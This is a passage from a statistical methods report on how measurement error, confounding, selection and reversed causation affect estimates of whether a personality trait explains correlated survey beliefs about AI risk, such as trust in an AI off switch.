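*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) demonstrates the problem with a simulation of 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, while neither affected the other. Sales and deaths correlated at .49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature correctly reduced this to about zero. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of .40, left a highly significant partial correlation of .33, falsely suggesting that sales and deaths were related even after accounting for heat. This false finding appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

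A reliability of .40 is ordinary for a single question. Westfall and Yarkoni note that if a six-item scale has a respectable reliability of .8, each item has a reliability of only about .4.

They also calculated how often the same mistake would occur in other studies. Their table covers cases where the control variable fully explains the link between a predictor and an outcome, so a test at the usual threshold should detect a remaining link only 5% of the time.

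| Sample size | Control's true correlation with each variable | False findings at reliability .4 | False findings at reliability .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | .6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | .5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | .4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | .3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | .2 | 76% | 25% |

In a study of cruxes, the trait is the control, one crux is the predictor and the other is the outcome. The table gives the predictor the same reliability as the control, which lowers the rates of false findings because noise in the predictor weakens the leftover correlation. With a perfectly measured predictor, the 20% in the second row would be about 44% (calculated here). *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* (Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre, 2020) reports the same pattern in simulations, with false findings most common when the control was noisy and the other two variables were measured well.

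Larger samples make the mistake more likely. The leftover partial correlation is a real feature of the scores, so adding people doesn't shrink it, but it does narrow the margin of error until the interval excludes zero. In the worked example, the cruxes correlated at .40 and the partial correlation was .25. If optimism actually explains the whole link and the .25 comes entirely from a noisy scale, a study of 50 people would find a significant partial correlation about 42% of the time, a study of 111 people 76% of the time, and a study of 1,000 people practically always (calculated here).

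Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false findings are most common when reliability is moderate and become rarer as it approaches zero. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) traced this result to the assumption that the predictor and the control are equally reliable. If both are extremely noisy, nobody can detect any correlation, true or false. They also examined the structure of the common-cause claim, in which one noisily measured variable causes two others. In that case, the correlation that remains between the two after controlling for their cause falls steadily as the control's reliability rises, so improving the trait scale always helps, even when the scale is very unreliable to begin with.

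The statistician Gelman, in *Problems with “incremental validity”*, agrees that noisy controls leave false links behind, but he dislikes counting false findings because he doubts that any effect is exactly zero. Noisy controls also bias the estimates themselves, whether or not anyone runs a significance test. In another example from Westfall and Yarkoni, the true partial correlation is .01, the control is strongly related to both variables, and the reliabilities are .4. With 100 people, the average estimate is .22, and the middle 95% of estimates runs from .02 to .40, which excludes the true value.

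### Correcting the explained share

The size of the error follows from the definition of reliability. Let T be the trait itself and S the questionnaire score, both standardized. Reliability is the fraction of the variance in S that isn't random error, so

S = √reliability × T + random error

The random error is unrelated to the cruxes, so it contributes nothing to the average of S × A or of S × B. This gives

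r(SA) = √reliability × r(TA)

r(SB) = √reliability × r(TB)

Multiplying the two lines gives

r(SA) × r(SB) = reliability × r(TA) × r(TB)

The apparent contribution is therefore the true contribution multiplied by the reliability. If a trait explains an entire correlation but its scale has a reliability of .60, it will seem to explain 60%. To correct for this, the researcher divides by the reliability:

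explained share = r(SA) × r(SB) ÷ [r(AB) × reliability]

This is an application of a correction for noisy correlations that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

Random error in the answers about the cruxes needs no such correction. Noise in the off-switch answers multiplies both r(SA) and r(AB) by the square root of those answers' reliability. This factor cancels because one correlation is on the top of the fraction and the other is on the bottom. Noise in the answers about the warnings cancels in the same way. The errors in the two answers must be independent of each other and of the trait score, which they won't be if a habit of agreeing affects all three.

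In the worked example, the two cruxes correlated at .40 with each other. The optimism score correlated at .50 with trust in the off switch and at .40 with the view that warnings are exaggerated. The table shows what those figures imply at different reliabilities of the optimism score. The last column uses the earlier formula for the partial correlation, with r(SA) and r(SB) each divided by the square root of the reliability.

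| Reliability of the optimism scale | Explained share | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | .25 |
| .90 | 56% | .23 |
| .80 | 63% | .20 |
| .70 | 71% | .16 |
| .60 | 83% | .10 |
| .50 | 100% | .00 |
| .40 | 125% | −.21 |

The same survey answers could mean that optimism explains half of the link, five sixths of it or all of it, depending on how reliable the scale is. The trait would explain the whole link whenever the scale's reliability equals the uncorrected share, which is .50 here. A researcher who finds an uncorrected share of 50% can therefore ask whether her scale's reliability could be as low as .50.

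The partial correlations in the table hold only if the cruxes are measured without error, because that error doesn't cancel out of the formula. If both crux questions had a reliability of .70 and the optimism scale had a reliability of .60, the partial correlation would be .19 instead of .10. The explained share would still be 83%, which is another reason to report it.

Correcting for measurement error can't turn a weak explanation into a strong one. Even if the agreeableness scale in the American sample had a reliability of only .60, agreeableness would explain an estimated 20% of a .40 correlation between cruxes after the correction, compared with about 12% before it.

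### Noise also affects the chain claim

The uncorrected figures in the worked example fitted neither the pure common-cause claim nor the chain from optimism through the off switch to the warnings, but measurement error could explain both misfits. The pure common-cause claim fits perfectly if the optimism scale has a reliability of .50.

To test the chain, the researcher holds the off-switch belief fixed, so the result depends on the reliability of the off-switch question. After correction for measurement error, the chain predicts that optimism and the exaggerated-warnings belief will correlate at .50 × .40 divided by that reliability. The prediction matches the observed .40 if the reliability is .50, which would be quite normal for a single question. Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether a gene affects one characteristic only through another. *Orienting the causal relationship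 between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* shows that any imprecision in measuring the intermediate characteristic leaves an association that should have vanished.

*The trouble with triples*, a study of measurement error in mediation analysis, shows more generally that when researchers measure three variables with error, data from any causal structure will be consistent with partial mediation. Partial mediation means that a third variable accounts for some of a correlation but not all of it. Researchers who ignore the error become more likely to infer partial mediation as their samples grow, even if no indirect effect exists. Error in the middle variable matters most. Three observed variables also don't contain enough information to estimate both the causal effects and the errors, so researchers need more measurements.

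She should therefore ask two or three questions about each crux and use a good trait scale. If she can add only a few questions and mainly wants to estimate the explained share, she should use them to measure the trait, because noise in the cruxes cancels out of the share.

### When the reliability is uncertain

The correction assumes that the reliability is known, but researchers usually have only an estimate from their own sample, such as Cronbach's alpha. In an example from *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019), two questionnaires about how children see themselves correlated at .57 among 488 pupils, and their estimated reliabilities were about .56 and .55. Spearman's correction put the true correlation at 1.03, which is impossible. Moss's 95% interval, which allows for the uncertainty in all three estimates, runs from .84 to 1, so the questionnaires may not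 measure exactly the same thing.

Short scales make alpha especially uncertain. Suppose a three-item optimism scale has an alpha of .60 in a sample of 111 people. A formula that Moss uses gives a 95% interval for alpha of about .45 to .71 (calculated here). Dividing the uncorrected share of 50% by those limits gives a corrected share of 70% to 112%. That range doesn't include sampling error in the other correlations. The researcher couldn't tell whether optimism explains all of the link or leaves nearly a third of it unexplained. With 13 items and an alpha of .84, the interval for alpha would be about .79 to .88, and the corrected share would be between 57% and 63%.

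Alpha can also be wrong for reasons that a larger sample won't fix. It assumes that every item reflects the trait equally well. Moss cites a simulation in which breaking this assumption lowered alpha by as much as 20%, so that a scale with a true reliability of .70 would have an alpha in the mid .50s. In the worked example, a researcher who used .55 instead of .70 would report that optimism explains 91% of the link when the right figure is 71%. Alpha can be too high if people's mood on the day affects all their answers, because the items will then correlate for a reason unrelated to any lasting disposition. Giving the scale to the same people again a few weeks later would help to separate mood from disposition.

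*Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019) replicates three classic experiments using repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, and reports that accounting for measurement error changed the results substantially. It warns that researchers who neglect this error may think they have discovered new phenomena.

### The latent-variable model

A researcher who has several items for a trait can make the correction without calculating alpha. In a *latent-variable model*, the trait is an unobserved variable that influences each item and each crux. The most common kind is a structural equation model, which estimates all these influences at once. For the items, it assumes that

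each item = loading × T + item error

An item's *loading* is how strongly the trait influences it. The trait influences the two cruxes with strengths a and b, as in the common-cause calculation. The model also estimates how strongly the other influences on the cruxes correlate, which is the part of the link that the trait doesn't explain.

The items' correlations with one another determine the loadings. Suppose the three optimism items have equal loadings and each pair correlates at .333. If optimism is all they have in common, the product rule applies to them too, so each loading is the square root of .333, or .577. Now suppose each item correlates .373 with trust in the off switch. That correlation is the loading times a, so a is .373 divided by .577, or about .65. If each item correlates .298 with the view that warnings are exaggerated, b is about .52. The product of a and b is .33, or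 five sixths of the .40 correlation between the cruxes. This matches the earlier answer because the three items sum to a score with an alpha of .60 that correlates .50 and .40 with the cruxes. Real items' loadings would differ from one another, and the model would allow for that.

Westfall and Yarkoni compared ordinary regression with a latent-variable model on data from 604 adults who had completed two personality inventories and reported how often they did things like borrowing money or playing chess. Both inventories measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists consider the two versions of each trait essentially the same. Ordinary regression nevertheless suggested that the two versions of a trait made separate contributions for many of the 60 groups of activities, while the latent-variable model almost never did. A study of AI cruxes that used ordinary regression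 with two openness scales could likewise report two dispositions where there is one.

The model makes two strong assumptions, that the items have nothing in common except the trait and that the error in each item is unrelated to whatever else influences the cruxes. If an item's content overlaps with the cruxes, people's views on AI affect their answers to both. This violates the second assumption, and the model attributes the resulting correlation to optimism.

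Correcting for random error then enlarges the error caused by content overlap. In the earlier example, faulty wording raised a trait's apparent share of a link from 10% to 44%. If that scale had a reliability of .60, the correction would raise the 44% to about 74%.

If only some items overlap with the cruxes, the overlap may show up in the data. An item that is related to a crux only through the trait should correlate with the crux in proportion to its loading. If a fourth optimism item had the same loading as the other three but correlated .55 with trust in the off switch, compared with .373 for the others, it would probably be partly about AI. She could drop it or add a direct link between the item and the crux to the model. But if every item overlaps to the same degree, the correlations will still look proportional to the loadings and the model may fit very well, so she needs to screen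 the wording carefully even when the fit is good.

Statistical methods that correct for correlated errors need extra data. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) describes a method that uses a second measurement of the variables for at least some participants. In its simulations with 400 people, how well the method performed depended on how many had the second measurement. For cruxes and traits, the second measurement would have to be free of the original fault, because repeating an item that makes people think of AI would repeat the error.

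Researchers could ask someone else, such as a friend, to rate how hopeful the respondent is about medical or transport technology. The friend may still know the respondent's views on AI, but won't share the respondent's way of reading the questions. *Analyzing Statistical Mediation with Multiple Informants* describes models that use reports from different informants as indicators of a single latent variable.

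Gelman supports latent-variable models in general but objects to advising researchers to adopt structural equation modelling. He thinks it often makes things worse when they use it to separate effects that their data can't separate. Yarkoni replied that his own dislike of the method had turned out to be a dislike of how people commonly use it. Their disagreement matters less for a model with one trait and two cruxes than for the elaborate models Gelman has in mind. But even the simpler model removes only random error and can't establish the causal order.

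### Reporting a range of reliabilities

If a trait is measured with only one item, the researcher can't estimate its reliability from the data and has to assume a value. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values to see whether the conclusion changes. They illustrated this by treating each personality score as a single item and predicting illegal drug use. Honesty-humility, a trait that only one of the inventories measures, added to the prediction only if the reliabilities were at least .78. The estimated reliabilities ranged from .66 to .79, so the evidence for that trait was weak at best. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes a similar check, which applies Spearman's correction to results from single questions.

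This practice is useful even when a scale has many items, because alpha may be biased. A study of cruxes should report the explained share at several reliabilities, as in the table above, and mark the one estimated from its own data. It should also report the reliability at which the trait would explain everything. The registered plan can fix the range of reliabilities, for example from .60 to .90, so that nobody picks one to get the answer they prefer.

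With the correlations in the worked example, a reliability below about .30 would require a set of correlations that no real variables could have (calculated for this report, assuming perfectly measured cruxes). An explained share above 100% may mean that the assumed reliability is too low, the trait items overlap with the cruxes, another influence pushes the cruxes in opposite directions, or the sample is too small.

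### Chance and the number of people

Sampling error is a separate problem that comes from studying some people rather than everyone. For a partial correlation of .25, the 95% interval runs from about .07 to .42 with 111 people, the size of Field's sample, and from about .19 to .31 with 1,000. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the interval.

A larger sample narrows the interval but does not correct for measurement error in the trait scale. If the optimism scale had a reliability of .50, the true partial correlation would be zero, yet the interval from the larger sample would run from .19 to .31. The added precision would make the wrong estimate more convincing.

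Sorjonen and colleagues provide a calculation that deals with both problems together by giving the reliability a control would need before a researcher could be confident that the control leaves something unexplained. In the worked example, the optimism scale would need a reliability of about .78 with 111 people, and about .57 with 1,000 (calculated here from their formula). They applied the method to a study that had concluded that frailty and depression each independently affect quality of life in elderly patients with heart failure, and found required reliabilities between .72 and .85. The method handles only one control at a time and treats the reliability as known.

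Confidence intervals for corrected correlations are too narrow if they treat the reliability as known. In Moss's simulations with samples of 50 to 400 people, standard 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 82% of the time on average. A researcher who uses a bootstrap should therefore recalculate alpha, or refit the latent-variable model, in every bootstrap sample.

For a three-item optimism scale with an alpha of .60, the corrected share in the worked example is 83%. Its interval would be 38% to 129% with 111 people and 68% to 98% with 1,000. These intervals are approximated here and include the uncertainty in alpha. Under the thresholds suggested for the registered plan, the smaller study would be inconclusive, but optimism would count as a major explanation in the larger one because the whole interval is above 50%. Without the correction, the larger study's interval would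 be about 42% to 58%, which would also be inconclusive.

A researcher may need many more people to show that a correlation remains after accounting for the trait. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated this for a control variable strongly related to both other variables, using a structural equation model that allows for the control's unreliability. The table gives the approximate sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the partial correlation.

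| True partial correlation | Perfectly reliable control | Reliability .8 | Reliability .4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| .2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| .1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

The required sample sizes are much smaller if the control is only weakly related to the other variables. In a second simulation, which assumed weak relationships, a reliability of .4 raised them only to about 110, 300 and 1,000. The traits studied so far have correlated weakly with views of AI, so those figures may be closer to what a study of cruxes needs. But technology optimism or trust in long arguments would be a serious candidate only if it correlated strongly with the cruxes, and measuring it with a three-item scale could then require hundreds of extra respondents.

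## Confounding, selection and reversed causation

Even with a reliable scale and a thousand respondents, a trait can appear to explain a belief cluster without causing it. This happens if something else influences both the trait scores and the cruxes, or if the cruxes influence the trait scores.

### A community that shapes both

Suppose some people belong to a community that often discusses AI risk. Members pick up the community's views on the off switch and on whether warnings are exaggerated. They also get used to strange thought experiments, so they score higher on openness to experience. In this invented example, membership correlates .50 with openness and .60 with each of these two cruxes, scored so that higher means more concern. Nothing else links the variables, so openness affects neither crux and nobody infers one crux from the other.

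By Wright's method, the two cruxes correlate .60 × .60 = .36, because the only path between them runs through membership, and openness correlates .50 × .60 = .30 with each crux. By the product rule, openness seems to account for .30 × .30 = .09, a quarter of the correlation between the cruxes, although its real contribution is zero. Correcting for measurement error makes the mistake worse. If the openness scale had a reliability of .70, the correction would raise the apparent share to 36%.

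Holding membership fixed solves the problem in this example, because all three correlations fall to zero. But suppose the causation between openness and membership runs the other way, and open people join the community because they enjoy unusual ideas. The correlations would be the same, since confounding and mediation are statistically identical. Yet openness would then cause a quarter of the link, through the community, and adjusting for membership would wrongly remove that effect.

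Asking people when they joined the community provides some evidence about the direction of causation. If open people are more likely to join, new members should already score higher on openness than outsiders. If the community makes people more open, long-standing members should score higher than new ones. The second comparison is weaker evidence because members who never liked the thought experiments may have left.

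A rough measure of membership also leaves some of the confounding in place. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, warn that researchers often claim to have controlled for a variable when they have controlled only for a poor proxy of it. A yes-or-no question about membership doesn't distinguish someone who went to one meeting from someone who runs the meetings. If the answers had a reliability of .60, openness would still seem to explain about 12% of the correlation that remained after adjustment (calculated here).

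### Which background variables to adjust for

Adjusting for a background variable helps when that variable influences both the trait and the cruxes. But if the trait influences the background variable, which in turn influences the cruxes, adjustment removes part of the trait's real effect. To adjust, the researcher predicts each standardized crux from the standardized trait and the background variables together, then multiplies the trait's slopes for the two cruxes. This product replaces r(TA) × r(TB) in the explained share.

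| Variable | Could the trait influence it? | Effect of adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No | Helps |
| Gender | No | Helps |
| Education | Yes, if curious people study for longer | Helps, but may remove some real effect |
| Professional training | Yes, through the choice of field | Helps, but may remove some real effect |
| Exposure to AI safety arguments | Yes, if some people seek them out | May remove much of the real effect |
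| Social circle | Yes, through the choice of friends | May remove much of the real effect |
| Politics | Yes, and politics may also influence trait reports | Unclear |

Age and gender are the easier confounders to handle, because no personality trait can change them. *Age differences in conservatism*, a study of 2,373 people in Belgium and 939 in Poland, found that age was related to social and cultural conservatism partly through openness and need for closure. If older people also distrust predictions about AI because they remember earlier predictions that failed, a researcher who ignored age would mistake the effect of those memories for an effect of openness.

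Education is harder to adjust for, because it may shape people's traits as well as reflect them, and it may change how strongly a trait affects beliefs. In *Is the Personal Always Political?*, Osborne and Dufresne surveyed 13,203 people and found that the negative link between openness and conservatism was stronger among the more educated. They suggest that knowledge helps people align their ideology with their personality. If the same is true of AI, openness may have little effect on people who have never heard the arguments about off switches. An ordinary adjustment would miss this, because it assumes the trait has the same effect on everyone. The researcher should also calculate the explained share separately for people who know the arguments and people who don't.

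Professional training raises a similar problem, since people who enjoy hard thinking may be more likely to choose machine learning. Measuring traits in the first week of a doctoral programme, before most of the training, would help separate the choice of field from its effects. Where people studied may matter more than whether they work in academia or industry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% in both academia and industry. But it was 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. People in different regions may also answer personality questionnaires differently, so an international study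 should adjust for region.

Exposure to the arguments and social circle are difficult to adjust for because they are probably among the main ways a disposition could affect beliefs about AI risk. An open person might read an odd essay about machine goals, enjoy it and make friends with others who did. Adjusting for reading and friendships would then remove the effect the researcher is looking for. But some people first hear the arguments by chance, for example from a flatmate or in a compulsory course. Comparing only these people would show whether the trait affects how people respond to the arguments, separately from whether they seek them out.

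When the direction of causation is unclear, the researcher should report the explained share with and without the adjustment. In the community example, she would report a quarter and zero. The range is wide because the answer depends on whether openness leads people to join the community.

### People who have thought more about AI

Prior thought about AI is a background variable that could be a cause, a mediator or an effect. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimated probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought little.

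They also compared the share of each group that passed a 10% threshold for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, but two of the published figures appear to be swapped. As printed, 71% of those who had thought more passed the threshold for an extremely bad outcome and 41% passed it for an extremely good one. Yet that group's median estimates were 5% for the bad outcome and 15% for the good one, so at most half could have passed the threshold for the bad outcome and at least half must have passed it for the good one. Swapping the figures removes the conflict and puts 38.5% of the two groups combined above the threshold for the bad outcome, close to the 38% reported for all respondents.

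| Passed a 10% threshold for | Thought little | Thought more, as printed | Thought more, with the figures swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% | 71% |
| An extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% | 41% |

If the figures are swapped, people who had thought more were slightly more likely to take both extremes seriously. The correlation between prior thought and passing the threshold for the bad outcome would be about .07, compared with about .36 for the printed figures (calculated here). A confounder could distort the explained share a good deal if it correlates .36 with a crux, but hardly at all if it correlates .07, so the raw data are worth checking before planning a study from these results.

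Grace and colleagues leave open the direction of the link between thinking about AI and being concerned about it. Thinking more about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think more about AI because they are already concerned. The direction matters when testing the effect of need for cognition. If people who enjoy thinking spend more time thinking about AI and become more concerned as a result, prior thought is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes a real effect.

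If concern instead leads people to think about AI, adjusting for prior thought can create a correlation that wasn't there. Suppose need for cognition and concern are unrelated, but each correlates .40 with prior thought. The partial correlation between them, with prior thought held fixed, is

(0 − .40 × .40) ÷ (1 − .40²) = −.19

This happens because someone who dislikes thinking but has thought a great deal about AI probably had another reason, such as concern. Statisticians call a variable that two others influence a *collider*, and Yu and colleagues include selecting on one among common mistakes. Adjusting for every available variable can therefore add bias, so the registered plan should list each adjustment and the causal assumption behind it.

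### Recruiting people from opposite camps

The way a researcher recruits people can also create a cluster. Suppose she invites equal numbers of worried and unworried people, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its adversarial collaboration. Suppose also that the trait and the two cruxes are unrelated to one another within each group, but that the groups' averages differ by two within-group standard deviations on each crux and by one on the trait.

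When she pools the groups, each person's score on a crux is the group's average plus the person's own deviation from it. The deviations have a variance of 1. The two group averages lie one unit above and one unit below the overall mean, which adds another 1, so the total variance is 2. The deviations on the two cruxes are unrelated, so the covariance comes only from the group averages and is 1. The cruxes therefore correlate at 1 ÷ 2 = .50.

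On the trait, the averages lie half a unit above and below the mean, so the total variance is 1.25. The average product of the trait and either crux is ½ × 1 = .5, which gives a correlation of

.5 ÷ √(1.25 × 2) = about .32

The trait's apparent contribution is .32 × .32 = .10, a fifth of the correlation between the cruxes. But within each group, knowing someone's trait score or their answer on one crux doesn't help predict anything else about them. The pooled correlations depend on whom she invited, and would have been smaller if she had also invited people with middling views.

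To get a *within-group estimate*, she subtracts the group's average from each person's score before calculating the correlations. In this example they all become zero, so there is no cluster left to explain. In real data, the trait has to explain only the correlation that remains within the groups. The adversarial collaboration, with 22 people in two groups, was too small for this. A within-group correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from about −.43 to .43 (calculated here).

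Within-group estimates can also be too low, because people in the same camp hold similar views, and correlations shrink when views vary less. In the worked example, technology optimism explained half of a .40 correlation between the cruxes. If that population were split at the median level of trust in the off switch, the correlation within each half would be about .25, and optimism would explain about 41% of it (calculated here, assuming bell-shaped scores).

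A researcher would do better to recruit people without regard to their views, for example from a conference's list of authors, and to record their community or employer. She can then report the pooled and within-group estimates and explain any difference between them. The pooled estimate would at least describe a real population, unlike one from two hand-picked camps.

Even with neutral recruitment, people can select themselves by choosing whether to answer. Few of the people Field contacted responded, and Grace and colleagues heard back from only 15%. Their invitations described the survey vaguely and offered $50, and they found no sign of response bias large enough to matter much. If curiosity and concern were unrelated but each correlated .30 with willingness to respond, and the most willing 15% answered, the two would correlate about −.08 among respondents (calculated here). This distortion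 is worth checking for, but it is much smaller than the one that recruiting from opposite camps creates.

### When beliefs change the trait score

Adopting a belief may change how people see themselves. Someone who decides that AI is dangerous may see that decision as proof of an open mind. Suppose two cruxes correlate .40 because people infer one from the other, and each crux then influences how open-minded people say they are, with a standardized effect of .25. The trait score will correlate .25 + .40 × .25 = .35 with each crux. The trait will seem to explain about .12 of the .40 correlation, or 31%, even though it influences neither crux.

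Political psychologists have studied this problem longer than anyone studying AI, because they have often assumed that personality causes political views. *A critical evaluation and research agenda* reviews the claim that conservatives and liberals have different psychological dispositions, and calls the claim's empirical basis "quite narrow". Most of the evidence comes from adults who described their personality and politics at a single point in time.

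#### Twins and a reversed label

Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi (2012), in *Correlation not causation*, tried to determine the direction with a genetically informative sample, which means one that includes relatives such as twins. An invented example shows how twins can help. Suppose a trait and an attitude correlate .30 in the same person, the trait correlates .50 between identical twins, and the attitude correlates .70 between them. Each explanation predicts a different correlation between one twin's trait and the other twin's attitude:

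| Explanation | Calculation | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The trait influences the attitude | .30 × .50 | .15 |
| The attitude influences the trait | .30 × .70 | .21 |
| The same genes influence both | all of the .30 | .30 |

The last figure is the highest because identical twins share whatever genes produce the correlation. Random error in the trait scores can obscure these differences, as it does in the test of cruxes.

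Verhulst and colleagues concluded that personality traits don't cause people to develop political attitudes, and that a common genetic factor explains the correlation between the two. But in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does personality cause politics?* (2016), they also suggest that the genetic component of political attitudes may contribute to the development of personality.

If a common genetic factor also explained the AI cruxes, a measured trait would be a marker of the cause rather than the cause itself. The shared-disposition account could still be right, since a genetic factor that influences people's thinking on many subjects is close to a general disposition, and the researcher would only have mislabeled it as the measured trait.

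Four years later, the same researchers published a correction. An error in the codebook had switched "liberal" and "conservative", so the published relationships with personality were reversed. The erratum by Verhulst and colleagues reports that people higher in neuroticism tend to be more economically conservative. The mistake affected several papers. *Corrigendum to the nature of the relationship between personality traits* credits a journal with raising the possibility of a coding error.

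Coding a crux or the trait backwards doesn't change the explained share. If a researcher accidentally reverses one crux, say A, r(TA) and r(AB) both change sign and their ratio stays the same. If she reverses the trait, both of its correlations change sign and their product stays the same. She could therefore publish the correct explained share but get backwards who is worried. She can guard against this by including a group whose views she already knows, and by comparing the direction of each correlation with the registered plan. If AI safety researchers seem to trust the off switch most, for example, the data are probably miscoded.

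#### Following the same people over time

Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2021), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences*, used three long-running surveys that asked the same people about their personality and politics several times. They tested whether people's trait scores in one round predicted their political views in the next, controlling for their earlier political views. They also tested whether political views predicted later trait scores, controlling for earlier trait scores. In the Netherlands and Germany, the trait was a "closed" personality, meaning high conscientiousness and low openness. In the United States, it was authoritarianism, measured by the values people want children to learn.

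The table shows some of their standardized coefficients. Each cell has two because there were three waves.

| Survey and political view | Trait on later view | View on later trait |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, right-wing view of immigration | .06 and .07 | .03 and .01 |
| Germany, right-wing self-description | .02 and .04 | .01 and .02 |
| United States, conservative view of abortion | .08 and .13 | .13 and .14 |

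In the American case, political views predicted later trait scores about as well as trait scores predicted later political views, though the effects are small. Some views did not predict later trait scores. For instance, neither party identification nor authoritarianism predicted the other.

A second kind of model, which separates lasting differences between people from changes within a person, showed no effect of traits on politics or of politics on traits. Bakker and colleagues distrust that result because the waves were years apart, and traits and politics may affect each other much faster. They add that the result, if correct, would be consistent with a genetic factor influencing both.

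They also ran two experiments to test whether thinking about politics makes people describe themselves in a more politically typical way. Participants first reported their politics. At least a week later, 1,756 Americans returned in one experiment and 2,020 in the other. They were randomly assigned to answer questions about either politics or their internet use, and then completed a personality or authoritarianism questionnaire. If thinking about politics does have this effect, personality should be more closely related to politics among those who answered the political questions.

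The results pointed that way but were weak. In the personality experiment, the difference between the groups was .04 for the overall measure of politics, which missed the preregistered threshold (one-sided p = .08). The difference for symbolic politics, which combined party, ideology and presidential approval, met the threshold (p = .03). In the authoritarianism experiment, the difference met the threshold for only one of three measures.

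Even a small shift in a trait's correlations can substantially change the explained share. If answering questions about AI first raised a trait's correlation with each of two cruxes from .20 to .24, its apparent contribution would rise by 44%. Measuring the traits in a separate session prevents this short-term effect, but it can't correct for a change from the years before the survey. If only half of each correlation between trait and crux came from the trait's influence, its true contribution would be a quarter of the calculated one.

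Longer studies give little evidence that openness changes political beliefs or that political beliefs change openness. Danny Osborne and Chris Sibley followed New Zealanders over nine annual waves. According to PsyPost's *Openness does not predict within-person changes in political beliefs*, people whose openness changed did not later change their politics accordingly. Bakker and colleagues report that the same study found no effect of ideology on openness. Osborne suggests that an early "first cause" may link personality and ideology, leaving them correlated across people even though they don't change together within a person over time.

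A null result in a study of change doesn't rule out a common cause. If openness influenced people's first opinions about AI and those opinions then settled, later changes in openness wouldn't predict changes in opinion, but openness would still help explain why the cruxes correlate. The best time to look for the effect is while people are forming their opinions.

Measuring traits in childhood rules out reversed causation, since politics at 40 can't have influenced curiosity at seven, but the traits may change before adulthood. PsyPost's *Childhood personality might not predict political ideology in adulthood, new findings suggest* describes two British studies, with 13,822 people in total, that found no consistent link between personality at ages five to eleven and adult ideology. A weak link could mean only that the traits had changed in between.

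Researchers studying AI have an advantage here, because most people had no opinion about AI off switches until recently. The Dutch survey measured the Big Five in 2008, 2013 and 2019, before chatbots made AI a common topic. If its organisers added questions about the cruxes, researchers could compare the answers with trait scores that those opinions are very unlikely to have influenced. The three measurements would also show how stable each trait is. However, few people in a general survey will have thought hard about the cruxes, and using old scores doesn't remove confounding by education or anything else that came earlier.

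### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

No survey can measure every possible confounder. A *sensitivity analysis* shows how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn a result. Let g be the hidden cause's correlation with the trait and h its correlation with each crux. With the hidden cause held fixed, the trait's slope for crux A would be

slope = [r(TA) − g × h] ÷ (1 − g²)

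The formula for crux B uses r(TB) instead. The trait's adjusted contribution is the product of the two slopes, as with measured background variables.

In the worked example, optimism correlated .50 with one crux and .40 with the other, and it explained half of the .40 correlation between the two cruxes. Suppose the researcher overlooked a cause as strong as the community described earlier, with g at .50 and h at .60.

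| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for the off switch | (.50 − .30) ÷ .75 | .27 |
| Slope for exaggerated warnings | (.40 − .30) ÷ .75 | .13 |
| Adjusted contribution | .27 × .13 | .036 |
| Adjusted explained share | .036 ÷ .40 | 9% |

Optimism would go from explaining half of the link to explaining less than a tenth of it.

The next table shows how strongly a hidden cause would have to correlate with both cruxes to reduce optimism's share to one fifth, the registered plan's limit for a minor explanation.

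| Correlation with optimism | Correlation needed with each crux |
|---|---|
| .30 | .63 |
| .40 | .52 |
| .50 | .46 |
| .60 | .44 |

She can judge whether such a cause is plausible by comparing these figures with the correlations of variables she has measured. In Stein and colleagues' American sample, age correlated −.12 with attitudes to AI. If a hidden cause correlated only .12 with each crux, in the same direction as it correlated with optimism, it could not reduce the share that optimism explains below about 48%, however strongly it was related to optimism. Belonging to an opposing camp is a much more serious threat. In the example of the two pooled groups, camp membership correlates .71 with each crux and .45 with the trait. A hidden division that strong would reduce optimism's share to about 6%.

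A hidden cause can also make the trait seem less important than it is. If people who work in technology tend to be more optimistic but trust the off switch less, because they have seen systems fail, their work will hide some of optimism's effect on that trust. She should therefore repeat the calculation with g and h of opposite signs. Reversed causation needs a separate check, because this calculation assumes that the trait influences the cruxes and not the reverse.

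## What a partial result means

In the worked example, technology optimism explained half of the correlation between trust in the off switch and the view that warnings are exaggerated. Many psychologists would call this *partial mediation*. The result doesn't establish that the trait is one part of the cause or that some other process, such as inference, is the rest, though the name suggests both.

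### Where "full" and "partial" come from

The terms come from a 1986 article by Reuben Baron and David Kenny, which other works have cited nearly 125,000 times, according to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*. To show that a variable X affects an outcome Y through a mediator M, Baron and Kenny recommended three regressions:

1. Predict M from X, to check that X affects the mediator.
2. Predict Y from X, to check that there is an effect to explain.
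3. Predict Y from both X and M, to check that M affects Y and see how much of X's effect remains.

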